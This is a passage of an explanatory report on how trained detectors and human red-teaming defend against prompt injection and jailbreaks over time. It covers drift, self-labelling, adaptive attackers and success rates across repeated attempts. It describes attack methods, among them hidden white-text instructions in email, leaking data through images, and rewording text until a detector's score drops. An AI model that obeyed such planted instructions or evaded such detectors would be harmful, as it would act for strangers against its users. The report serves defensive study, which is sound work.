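# Trained classifiers and human red-teaming as defences against prompt injection over time

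## How detectors and human red-teaming defend against prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots and AI assistants. The attacker writes text that makes the software follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The problem has grown as companies have connected these models to email, web pages and files, because strangers write much of that content. One common defence is a detector, a classifier trained to label text as malicious or benign before or after the main model processes it. Another is human red-teaming, in which staff, hired experts or a paid crowd carry out organised test attacks. Attackers keep changing their methods, so good results at launch are weak evidence of how well either defence will work a year later.

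### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message looks like an ordinary note from a supplier but contains an instruction in white type on a white background, which the worker cannot see. It tells any AI system processing the message to end its summary with praise for a sandwich shop. The assistant's software joins the worker's request and the emails into a single input, and if the model treats the hidden instruction as part of its task, the summary ends with an advertisement. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction placed in material the system reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result (the output of a search or of another program the system calls).

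An injected sandwich recommendation does no harm, but an attacker can use the same route to ask an assistant to forward confidential messages. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The attacker does not need white text, since even a plain text file can carry an injection, as Microsoft (2025) notes in an account of its own defences.

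In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. If the employer has limited the assistant to questions about email, for example, a worker might tell it to ignore that limit and write limericks. The target is the employer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, and traces indirect injection to the fact that language models are designed to take in instructions and data through one channel. A similar flaw underlies SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

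A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to break its own safety rules, for instance by answering a question its developer trained it to refuse. The sandwich sentence is not a jailbreak, because the assistant is allowed to recommend lunch, but it came from someone who should not be giving the assistant instructions. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and usage is still inconsistent. NIST counts jailbreaks among direct attacks, whereas Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a detector that developers can download, labels both injections and jailbreaks "malicious". Anyone comparing detectors has to check which threat the test contained, since a high score on jailbreaks is weak evidence that a detector will catch injections in email.

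### How a detector works

Building a detector starts with labelled examples. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of the same name on 20,000 examples, roughly half benign and half malicious. The benign examples came from chatbot conversations and ordinary requests of the kind that applications send to a model. For the malicious examples, the team used a few published techniques to insert instructions into ordinary requests, and added entries from a public hacking contest.

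The benign examples need as much care as the attacks, because a classifier learns any feature that separates the two groups. Attack texts often tell a model to ignore something, so Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, included harmless prompts with the same vocabulary, such as a programming question about ignoring whitespace. Kale and Vishwanath found a subtler shortcut in the usual training data for agents, assistants that carry out tasks over several steps. In that data, injections arrive at predictable points in a conversation and make the text longer. A simple statistical model given only positions and lengths separated attacked from unattacked moments nearly as well as detectors trained the standard way.

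Many detectors are small language models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of one narrow task. In Akhi's procedure, for example, DeBERTa-v3, an open-source language model from Microsoft, converts up to 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) into a list of numbers. A final layer converts that list into two values, one for benign and one for malicious. After each batch of 16 prompts, the training program compares these values with the true labels and adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) to reduce the error. Training takes two passes through about 4,200 prompts. Larger models can do much better. At the same rate of false alarms, Jacob and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter detector caught 94.8% of attacks, while their 184-million-parameter version caught 43.2%.

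A probe does without the separate model. While the assistant's own model processes an email, it produces long lists of numbers at every layer, its internal activations, and a probe computes a score from one of those lists. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, used a linear probe, the simplest kind:

z = w · h + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

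Here h is the list of activations just before the model begins its reply, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that p, a number between 0 and 1, is near 1 when the model has just processed an injection and near 0 otherwise. This adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed h. But only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot add its own probe.

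Either design outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. The usual default of 0.5 treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Jacob and colleagues instead decided what false positive rate they could tolerate and searched for the threshold that produced it. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 94.8% of attacks, and at 0.1% it caught 65.3%. They tuned the threshold on their final test data and acknowledged that they should have used separate data, so a deployed detector would probably not match its target rate so exactly.

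The last step is responding to a detected injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier that the company updates continually, only flags the text, so the application must block it or take some other action. Microsoft Defender for Office 365, which filters mail, now blocks messages that contain prompt injections before they reach a mailbox, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). The office worker would then never receive the supplier's note or any invoice it contained.

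Some detectors only warn the model about suspicious content. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe in the company's programming agent that scans files, web pages and other tool results. When one looks suspicious, the software adds a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request. For models that operate a computer through screenshots, Anthropic uses classifiers that steer the model to ask the user for confirmation before it acts. Other developers can start from Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, or from the public classifiers of ProtectAI and deepset, both built on DeBERTa-v3.

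### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

Almost all email is harmless, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. This is called the base-rate problem. If 100 of 1,000,000 emails carry injections, a detector with a 95% true positive rate catches 95 of them. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless emails. At 0.1%, it flags about 1,000.

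| True and false positive rates | Injections caught | Injections missed | False alarms | Real injections among flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 1% | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 95% and 0.1% | 95 | 5 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 65.3% and 0.1% (PromptShield's rates) | 65 | 35 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 16 |

The middle row assumes that a detector can cut its false alarms to a tenth without losing any detections. PromptShield could not do this, and at its measured rates the stricter threshold lets 30 more attacks through. Groq, a company that hosts AI models, lists a 97.5% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for Llama Prompt Guard 2. Those are good figures, but they would still mean about 10,000 false alarms in this example.

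A second check can absorb many false alarms. The detector passes whatever it flags to a slower and more careful model, which takes about a second per item, so 10,000 false alarms take a little under three hours to check. Kale and Vishwanath calculated the load for probes on six open models, assuming that 1% of tool results carry an attack, which is higher than estimates for web pages. At the default threshold, in applications that the training had covered, a standard probe sent a median of 315,000 of every million results to the second check, or 88 hours of work. They then retrained the probes with clean copies of the attacked conversations and with harmless text in the format of an attack, which cut the load to 74,000 results, or 21 hours. How many false alarms a company can accept depends mostly on what an alarm does, since losing an invoice is worse than spending an extra second of computing.

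### How a red-teaming cycle works

Human testers start from a scenario. For the email assistant, the organisers would set up a mailbox, give the assistant an ordinary task such as the morning summary, and define what counts as a win for the attacker, in this case a mention of the sandwich shop. They also decide what the tester controls. A tester in the position of a real outsider can only send email, not edit the assistant's settings.

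The tester sends a message, looks at the summary and rewrites the message if it failed. A person or a program then judges the outcome. In AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, banking, chat and travel applications that researchers use for such tests, a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. A detector's labels instead record whether the content contains an injection. If the assistant would ignore an injection in an email, the tester has failed, but the detector is still correct to flag it. The results of the two defences are therefore not directly comparable.

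Testers measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which means little unless the number of attempts is also given. VentureBeat reported figures from a system card, a developer's published report on a model's safety, that Anthropic released in February 2026. Against an agent working through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate without safeguards would have passed 99% within 24 attempts. The lower observed rate suggests that attacks succeeded quickly against some targets but repeatedly failed against others.

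Red-teamers record a successful attack in a report, with the message, the version of the assistant and the result, so that engineers can reproduce it. Engineers can then train the main model to resist the attack, retrain the detector, remove a permission, or require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. When the outside researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through images in an assistant's output, Microsoft blocked that route and then related ones, such as certain untrusted links. An injection may still fool the model, but it cannot leak data through those routes. Microsoft calls such a fix deterministic because it guarantees that a particular attack fails, whereas a detector is probabilistic and only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

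After a repair, the tester retries the original attack and then variations of it, because a repair that stops one wording may leave the underlying technique intact. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, resources or luck could exploit. It therefore recommends continuous evaluation after release.

Developers run some of this testing themselves. Anthropic has an internal team that continually attacks its browser agent. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, the company wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, but it gave no figures. Microsoft takes reports from outsiders such as Rehberger, and more than 800 people took part in its public contest, LLMail-Inject. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted a competition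 in which more than 400 participants attacked 13 models. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, worked on the resulting data with Gray Swan and several AI developers, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

### A component that blocks and a process that finds

A detector scores each email as it arrives. If it flags the supplier's note and the application blocks it, the attack stops there, even if no employee has seen that particular message before. Red-teaming blocks nothing until someone acts on what the testers find, such as the white-type trick. However, testers can find attacks that the detector scores as harmless, which the detector cannot identify by itself.

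Developers can use what red-teamers find to retrain the detector. According to Microsoft Azure's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the training material for the first Prompt Guard included data from red-teaming earlier versions of the model. The testers supply labelled examples, and the detector applies what it learned from them to every incoming document. The detector's alerts can also give testers some idea of what real attackers are trying. Microsoft, for example, can pass alerts from Prompt Shields to a portal where security staff compare them with other incidents.

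Detectors and human red-teaming can compete for the same budget, because money spent on testers' wages can't pay for labelling and computing. But where the attacks testers find are used in the next round of training, cutting the testers also deprives the detector of new examples. The detector needs examples of ordinary mail too. Because testers write only attacks, their work shows which attacks the detector misses but almost nothing about its false alarms.

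Both defences have to cope with drift, which is change over time in the attacks or the ordinary traffic they meet. Either kind can make a frozen detector, one that its developer does not retrain after release, less accurate. New attack techniques may lower its true positive rate. Its false positive rate may rise even if the attacks stay the same, for example if suppliers begin adding legitimate notes for AI assistants to their emails.

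An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes its attacks in response to a particular defence, for example by rewording an email until the detector's score falls below the threshold. Drift, by contrast, would happen even if no attacker knew about the detector. The model page for the first Prompt Guard warns that it is not immune to adaptive attacks, and anyone who downloads a public detector can test attacks on it in private.

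## What each approach must assume to keep pace with new attacks

A detector trained on this year's attacks will catch next year's only if they resemble the old ones in a way it has learned to recognise. Human testers help only if they find techniques that attackers later use, and if engineers act on the findings in time. Some of these assumptions are reasonable for jailbreaks but doubtful for indirect prompt injection.

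### The usual model of drift

Let x be an input, such as the text of an email, and y its label, 1 if malicious and 0 if benign. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreak detectors on dated prompts from ten months of 2023. They assumed that p(x), how common each input is, changes over time, while p(y|x), the probability that a given input is malicious, stays fixed. The overall share of malicious prompts, p(y), may change too. Under these assumptions, people send different prompts in December than in February, but a prompt that was a jailbreak in February is still a jailbreak in December.

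If this holds, the labels on old examples stay correct even as the examples become less typical, so a developer can keep them all and add newer ones. A frozen detector can still catch a smaller share of attacks over time. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 98% of attacks that use familiar techniques but only 40% of those that use a new one. If the new technique grows from nothing to a quarter of all attacks, the true positive rate falls from 98% to 83.5%.

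### When the correct label depends on the user's task

Fixed labels make sense for jailbreaks, because a prompt designed to get forbidden answers out of a model is a jailbreak whoever sends it. With prompt injection, the right label can depend on what the user asked the assistant to do. Suppose an office worker receives an email that says, "Please send the signed contract to the address below." If the worker has asked the assistant to finish the contract paperwork, sending the contract is part of the job. If the worker only asked for a summary of the morning's email, an assistant that sends the contract is following a stranger's instructions.

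*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant whose grammar checker returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity", which is an instruction but helps with the user's task. The paper therefore sorts inputs into those with instructions that conflict with the task, those with instructions that support it, and those with no instructions. The monitor described in *AgentWatcher* (2026), which checks untrusted text against written rules, also allows harmless instructions that the task requires. It can do this only because it receives the user's task along with the text.

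A detector that sees only the text has to average over all the requests users might have made. If q is the user's request, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, q) · p(q|x)

with the sum running over all possible requests. The left side can change even if every term p(y|x, q) stays fixed, because users start asking for different things. Suppose that 5% of the users who receive the contract sentence have asked only for a summary, and that a year later the figure is 40%, because the company has begun offering summaries to everyone. The probability that the assistant should ignore the sentence has risen eightfold without any attacker doing anything new.

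Jia and colleagues tested existing detectors on tool results from eight areas, such as shopping and coding. Some of the harmless results contained instructions. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of the harmless results, but it missed 70% to 100% of the hostile ones, depending on the area. Another detector, DataSentinel, wrongly flagged 48% of harmless results in entertainment and 46% in language tasks, but no more than 6% elsewhere. The test covered a single period, so neither problem is drift. Retraining on newer text will not fix a detector that lacks the information it needs to choose the right label.

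Their own detector, AlignSentinel, examines the main model's attention between the tool result and the user's request. Attention is the set of numbers that determine how strongly each word influences the processing of another. The detector made almost no errors on the same test, but the language model GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test material, which may have made the test easier. On an outside benchmark, the better of the detector's two versions still caught nearly all indirect attacks but missed 4% to 10% of direct ones.

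*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that uses the request differently. It converts the request and the whole document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, then repeats this with one sentence removed. The difference between the two embeddings shows how much that sentence changes the overall meaning. A classifier uses this difference and the sentence's own embedding to decide whether to delete the sentence. According to Liu and colleagues, most detectors that filter text still judge it without the request.

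With the request included, the assumption is that p(y|x, q) stays fixed. This is easier to defend but can still fail, because the same instruction may be legitimate from the worker's manager and hostile from an unknown sender, and an employer can change its rules about what the assistant may do.

### Gradual drift, sudden novelty and attackers who target the detector

Attacks drift gradually when people copy them from one another. Piet and colleagues used archived vote counts from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and rated jailbreaks, to estimate which ones were in use on a given day. They simulated novices who picked prompts with many votes and experienced users who picked prompts that were gaining votes quickly. In such a population, a new prompt spreads while older ones are still in use, so a detector has time to learn from the overlap. The change is probably smoother in the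 simulation than it would be in a log of real attacks.

A new technique can also appear suddenly and share almost nothing with earlier ones. Most early jailbreaks were role-playing stories written by people, but programs can now search for strings of near-nonsense that have the same effect. Piet and colleagues built a fallback monitor that does not rely on wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor extracts the suspected jailbreak from the prompt, combines it with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers those too. It can therefore detect attacks that look nothing like earlier ones, but only if a successful attack has a recognisable effect. The effect is harder to recognise in indirect injection, where it may be an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that the user did not ask for.

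The usual drift model fails most seriously when attackers target the detector. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to get around it. Liu and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who cannot see the detector or its threshold but can try attacks on the protected assistant and see the results. Such an attacker keeps only the attacks that the detector misses. The mix of future attacks then depends on the detector, and a high true positive rate on past attacks mostly measures how well it catches attacks that people have stopped using.

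One response is adversarial training, in which the developer alters the training attacks in ways an attacker might and teaches the detector to catch the altered versions too. In simplified form, Liu and colleagues minimise

α · (error on altered attacks) + (1 − α) · (error on the original examples)

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is ordinary training, and higher values give more weight to evasion, usually at some cost to the assistant's usefulness. In one version, a language model paraphrases the attacks without any feedback from the detector, which is cheap but much weaker than a real adaptive attacker. The method works to the extent that the developer's alterations resemble the ones attackers will make.

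Malware researchers have worked on this problem for longer. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *REPLICANT* that malware drifts partly because its developers keep adapting to avoid detection. In their experiments on Android malware, adversarial training became less protective as attackers gained modifications that the defender had not used in training. Updating a hardened detector with recent samples recovered the accuracy it had lost to drift but made it easier to evade, unless the update also included adversarial training. If prompt injection detectors behave similarly, a developer who retrains only on recent traffic could see better test scores while the detector becomes weaker against adaptive attackers.

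### When a detector can label its own training data

Paying people to label every new email would be very expensive, so some developers may prefer self-labelling. The current detector labels the new inputs, and the developer trains the next version as if those labels were correct. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) writes the basic step as

h′ = the classifier f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), h(x))

where h is the old classifier, h′ is the new one, and ℓ measures how far two predictions disagree. The true label y does not appear anywhere in the formula. The new classifier learns to agree with the old one on new material, so any improvement has to come from old predictions that were already mostly right.

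A classifier can adapt by retraining on its own labels when each period's data overlaps with the data from the period before. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports an experiment with portrait photographs that changed gradually. When the classifier labelled the final set directly and retrained on it, accuracy rose from 75% to 77%. When it labelled and retrained on the intermediate sets in order, accuracy reached 84%, because each change was small enough for the previous version to label most of the new photographs correctly.

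The same process can go wrong when the detector misses most examples of a new attack. Suppose attackers send 1,000 emails that use a new technique. If the detector flags 900 of them, nine out of ten examples carry the correct label in the next round of training, and the new version will probably catch nearly all such emails. But if it flags only 100, the other 900 enter the training set as harmless email, and retraining teaches the detector to let the technique through. An attacker who knew about the retraining could encourage this by sending messages that gradually become more like the intended attack.

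The first labels matter as much as the overlap. In Piet and colleagues' tests, self-labelling matched human labelling when it started from a month of human-labelled data, but not from a week. Retraining also has to be frequent enough that not much changes between rounds. For indirect injection, the detector needs the user's request when it labels data too, because the same sentence can be legitimate for one user and hostile for another. Self-labelling can't reveal an error that the detector makes consistently, so the correction has to come from elsewhere, such as a user's complaint or a red-teamer's report.

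### What human red-teaming must assume

For human red-teaming to keep pace, testers must find the techniques that real attackers will use, engineers must fix the weaknesses this reveals before attackers exploit them, each fix must stop more than the reported attack, and the testers' skill and incentives must last.

No one knows in advance which techniques attackers will choose, but human testers can at least respond to a particular defence in ways its designers did not expect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) called human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, while noting that large-scale testing is expensive and that testers vary in skill. Automated attackers may have come closer to matching them since then.

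Some evidence also suggests that testers and attackers working separately will find the same weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long Gray Swan competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially if they had worked on one of the more robust models. But the organisers chose the 44 scenarios and decided what counted as success. If no scenario included a shared calendar, for example, even the best testers would not find an attack that needs one.

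A repair can stop more attacks if engineers define the problem broadly. If testers report the white-type trick, a filter that removes white text will stop that email, but the attacker can switch to tiny type. A filter that removes all text the user cannot see would stop both. The competition produced clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five goals and at least two models. A repair that targets what the attacks in a cluster have in common could stop many of them, provided that attackers can't get the same effect by rewording them.

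Prizes affect what testers look for. The competition paid out $171,800 for more than 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 each. Part of the money rewarded the number of successes, which encourages testers to submit small variations of attacks that already work. Another part went to the first person to break a model, which encourages testers to try something new. A company that pays a fixed sum per find will probably have to raise it as its defences improve, or the best testers will move on to easier targets. Better defences give criminals the opposite incentive, because a technique that still works when most others have failed is worth more to them.

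### A race between new techniques and repairs

Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, gives a simple way to think about the speed of repair:

average number of unprotected techniques = new techniques per month × average delay in months

The delay runs from an attacker's first use of a technique to the day a working repair is deployed. Suppose attackers start using two new techniques a month. If repairs take 45 days, or one and a half months, an average of three techniques lack a working repair at any time. If repairs take 10 days, the average is about 0.7. These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because nobody sees every attack and people disagree about what counts as a new technique.

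If testers find a technique before attackers do and engineers have the repair ready in time, its delay is zero. If they manage this for half of all techniques and the rest still take 45 days, the average delay is 22.5 days and an average of 1.5 techniques are open at any time. Finding a technique early may save no time if the report then waits two months in a queue.

Narrow repairs make it harder to keep pace. Suppose half of all repairs, including repairs of repairs, leave open a variation that attackers find at once and that takes another 45 days to fix. Each technique then needs two repairs on average, and the number open at any time doubles from three to six. Techniques that nobody repairs are worse because they accumulate. If one technique in ten is never repaired, the number open grows by about 2.4 a year. The model also counts every technique equally, although one that leaks confidential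 files matters far more than one that inserts an advertisement.

The length of the delay depends partly on what engineers have to change. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading language model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can retrain a separate detector much more often. With weekly self-labelling, the delay might be only a few days for a technique that the detector already mostly recognises. If the detector mostly misses a technique, self-labelling never corrects this, and the delay lasts until a person or another system notices the technique.

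### How the number of attempts changes the result

Testers may miss a weakness simply because they stop too early. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A tester would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

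Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025, show how far results can differ from this formula's predictions. According to Anthropic's system card, Gray Swan measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using saved competition attacks that had worked on several models. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the figures from the company's chart. The table compares them with what the formula predicts from each model's single-attempt rate.

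| Model | 1 attempt, measured | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53.1% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58.0% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
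| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |

These rates probably cover direct injections and jailbreaks as well as indirect injections. The system card has one chart for indirect attacks alone and another for all three types. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, cites the 4.7% rate while discussing direct attacks.

The formula's predictions are too high for every model, and differences in difficulty between scenarios could again explain most of the gap. If an attempt succeeded 9% of the time in half of the scenarios, 1% of the time in a fifth of them, and never in the rest, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 4.7%, as it was for Opus 4.5. The chance of at least one success would be 32% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100, close to the measured figures. By then, attacks would have succeeded in almost all the easy scenarios, leaving mostly hard ones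 where further attempts rarely work. Other mixtures would fit too. The saved attacks may also have been so similar that a model which resisted one tended to resist the rest.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a more general version of this explanation for jailbreaks. They assume that the success probability varies between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β (this α has nothing to do with the one in adversarial training). The attack success rate after k attempts is then

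1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. When k is large, the share of requests that still resist shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), much more slowly than if every request were equally easy. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method could start behind another and overtake it by the 15th attempt, so a ranking based on single attempts can be misleading.

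Even this model does not fit Opus 4.5 well. With α = 1 and β = 20.3, it gives 4.7% after one attempt and 33% after ten, but 83% after 100, where the measured rate was 63%. A group of scenarios in which nearly every attack fails would explain the difference. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports such a split for jailbreaks. Some harmful requests succeeded on almost every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100, and the analysis needed a separate group with a success probability of zero. A request can appear to belong to this group by chance, since 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.6%.

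Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its indirect injections over 200 attempts. In coding tasks with extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer, the success rate was 0.3% for a single attempt and 10% after 200. The formula predicts about 45% after 200. An attacker that learns from its failures should succeed more often than the formula predicts, so differences between scenarios probably have a large effect here too.

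In computer-use tasks without extended thinking or added safeguards, Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0.71% to 28.6%. All the 200-attempt rates in that test are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 scenarios. If so, the difference between Sonnet 4.5's rates with safeguards (92.9%) and without them (85.7%) is a single scenario.

Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted values apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, model and judge. A new technique could make a scenario that withstood 100 attempts fail on the first, and a curve measured at launch can't predict when that will happen.

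## Tests of detectors on later or unfamiliar attacks

The most direct way to see whether a detector becomes less effective over time is to train it on attacks from one period and test it on attacks from a later one. This requires dated attacks, which are scarce. The most thorough test of this kind uses jailbreaks from 2023, and there seems to be no published equivalent for prompt injection. Researchers working on injection have mostly tested detectors on datasets or attack techniques left out of the training data. These tests measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar attacks, but not how soon real attackers will start using them.

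### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The team recovered 76 reusable jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the site. Each was a template with a blank for the harmful request. The team estimated the votes on days without a copy by interpolating between the nearest two copies, and treated each template's most popular day as its first day of use. For each day, it drew ten templates, about half chosen by simulated novices and half by simulated experienced users, and filled each blank with a different harmful request.

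The other jailbreaks came mainly from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Many of its labels were wrong for this purpose, so the team removed duplicates, checked the rest, and kept about 900 of 3,219 prompts. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a log of conversations with a public chatbot, but the team found 54 jailbreaks among 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a test model.

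The detector was a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the first month of data. The team kept one version frozen and retrained two others every week on all the data so far, one with human labels and one with self-labelling. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the test period and 94.5% in the last month. Both retrained versions averaged 99.7%, and the self-labelling version still caught 99.7% in the last month.

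The difference between 95.8% and 94.5% would by itself be weak evidence of decay, because the frozen detector's average has a margin of error of two percentage points across ten training runs. The monthly results are more convincing, as the share of jailbreaks that the frozen detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Retraining helped, but these results cannot show how much of the benefit came from newer examples, because by December the retrained detectors had also learned from about ten times as much data. A frozen detector trained on an equally large set of early prompts would have made a fairer comparison.

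The test was also fairly easy for a retrained detector. The 3,000 prompts came from 76 templates, an average of about 40 prompts each, so after a template's first week the detector has usually trained on it. Nobody in the data was trying to get past the detector, and the team left out attacks spread over several messages and those written for a single harmful request. As with PromptShield, setting the false positive rate at exactly 0.1% generally means choosing the threshold with hindsight. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, fixes every threshold before testing on unfamiliar inputs.

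### When self-labelling stopped helping

Piet and colleagues then weakened the conditions for self-labelling one at a time. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%, which is less strict than the 0.1% above.

| Conditions | Frozen | Retrained with human labels | Retrained with self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
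| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| As in the first row, with a model a third of the size | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| As in the first row, training only the final layer | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

Detectors trained on human labels scored at least 99.7% in every row, so the newer prompts contained what a detector needed to learn. Self-labelling was less accurate because the detector mislabelled some of those prompts. When it started from a single week of human labels, self-labelling did no better than the frozen detector at this false positive rate, and apparently did slightly worse. The team ran most of these experiments only once, so a difference of half a point may be noise.

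At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, retraining weekly on its own labels did help the detector with the same weak start, which caught 97.3% of jailbreaks against 95.5% for the frozen one. With monthly retraining it caught 95.6%, almost no gain. The schedule mattered less when the detector started with a full month of human labels. It then caught as many of the last month's jailbreaks with monthly retraining as with weekly.

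To save money, the detector can be retrained on only the half of the new prompts about which it is most uncertain, but this cut the true positive rate from 99.8% to 97.8%. Those prompts are the most useful for training, but the detector is also most likely to label them wrongly. The same selection might have worked well if people had labelled the prompts.

### Attacks from outside the collection

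People wrote nearly all the jailbreaks in the dataset. To test a different kind of attack, the team generated new ones with AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search for text that makes a model answer harmful requests. The team combined the programs' output with 50 harmful requests to make 2,800 prompts, and the test model gave harmful answers to about three-quarters of them. The self-labelling detector caught only 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the successful GCG prompts.

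Piet and colleagues built a fallback monitor that tries a suspected jailbreak on ten other harmful requests and raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm. It caught 51% and 79%. Many of its misses occurred because the software could not separate the jailbreak from the original request when part of the prompt was nonsense.

On the main dataset, the monitor was less accurate than the retrained detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. Its accuracy did not change over the ten months. Because it acts only after a harmful answer, its main use is to find new examples for people to examine and add to the training data. It caught three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the detector had missed.

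The retrained detector missed GCG attacks because the dataset contained none, although GCG was already public in 2023, the period the dataset covers. Weekly retraining keeps a detector up to date only with the attacks included in its training data.

Other methods look for changes in the traffic as a whole. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) compares a model's internal representations of incoming attacks with those of known sources and flags shifts large enough to justify a review. Unlike the fallback monitor, this method does not require a harmful answer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitors the distribution of a classifier's scores. In one experiment, real jailbreaks began to appear at step 500 of a stream of prompts. The monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 configurations, after about 33 steps on average. According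 to the paper, the change was artificial and the jailbreaks may have been older than the classifier's training data. This kind of alarm can also miss a new attack that is too rare to shift the overall distribution.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers often test injection detectors by pooling several public datasets, setting aside a random part for testing and training on the rest, so the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates a detector's scores, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, injections in emails and tool results, and ordinary prompts and emails. The detectors were probes on the activations of four open models.

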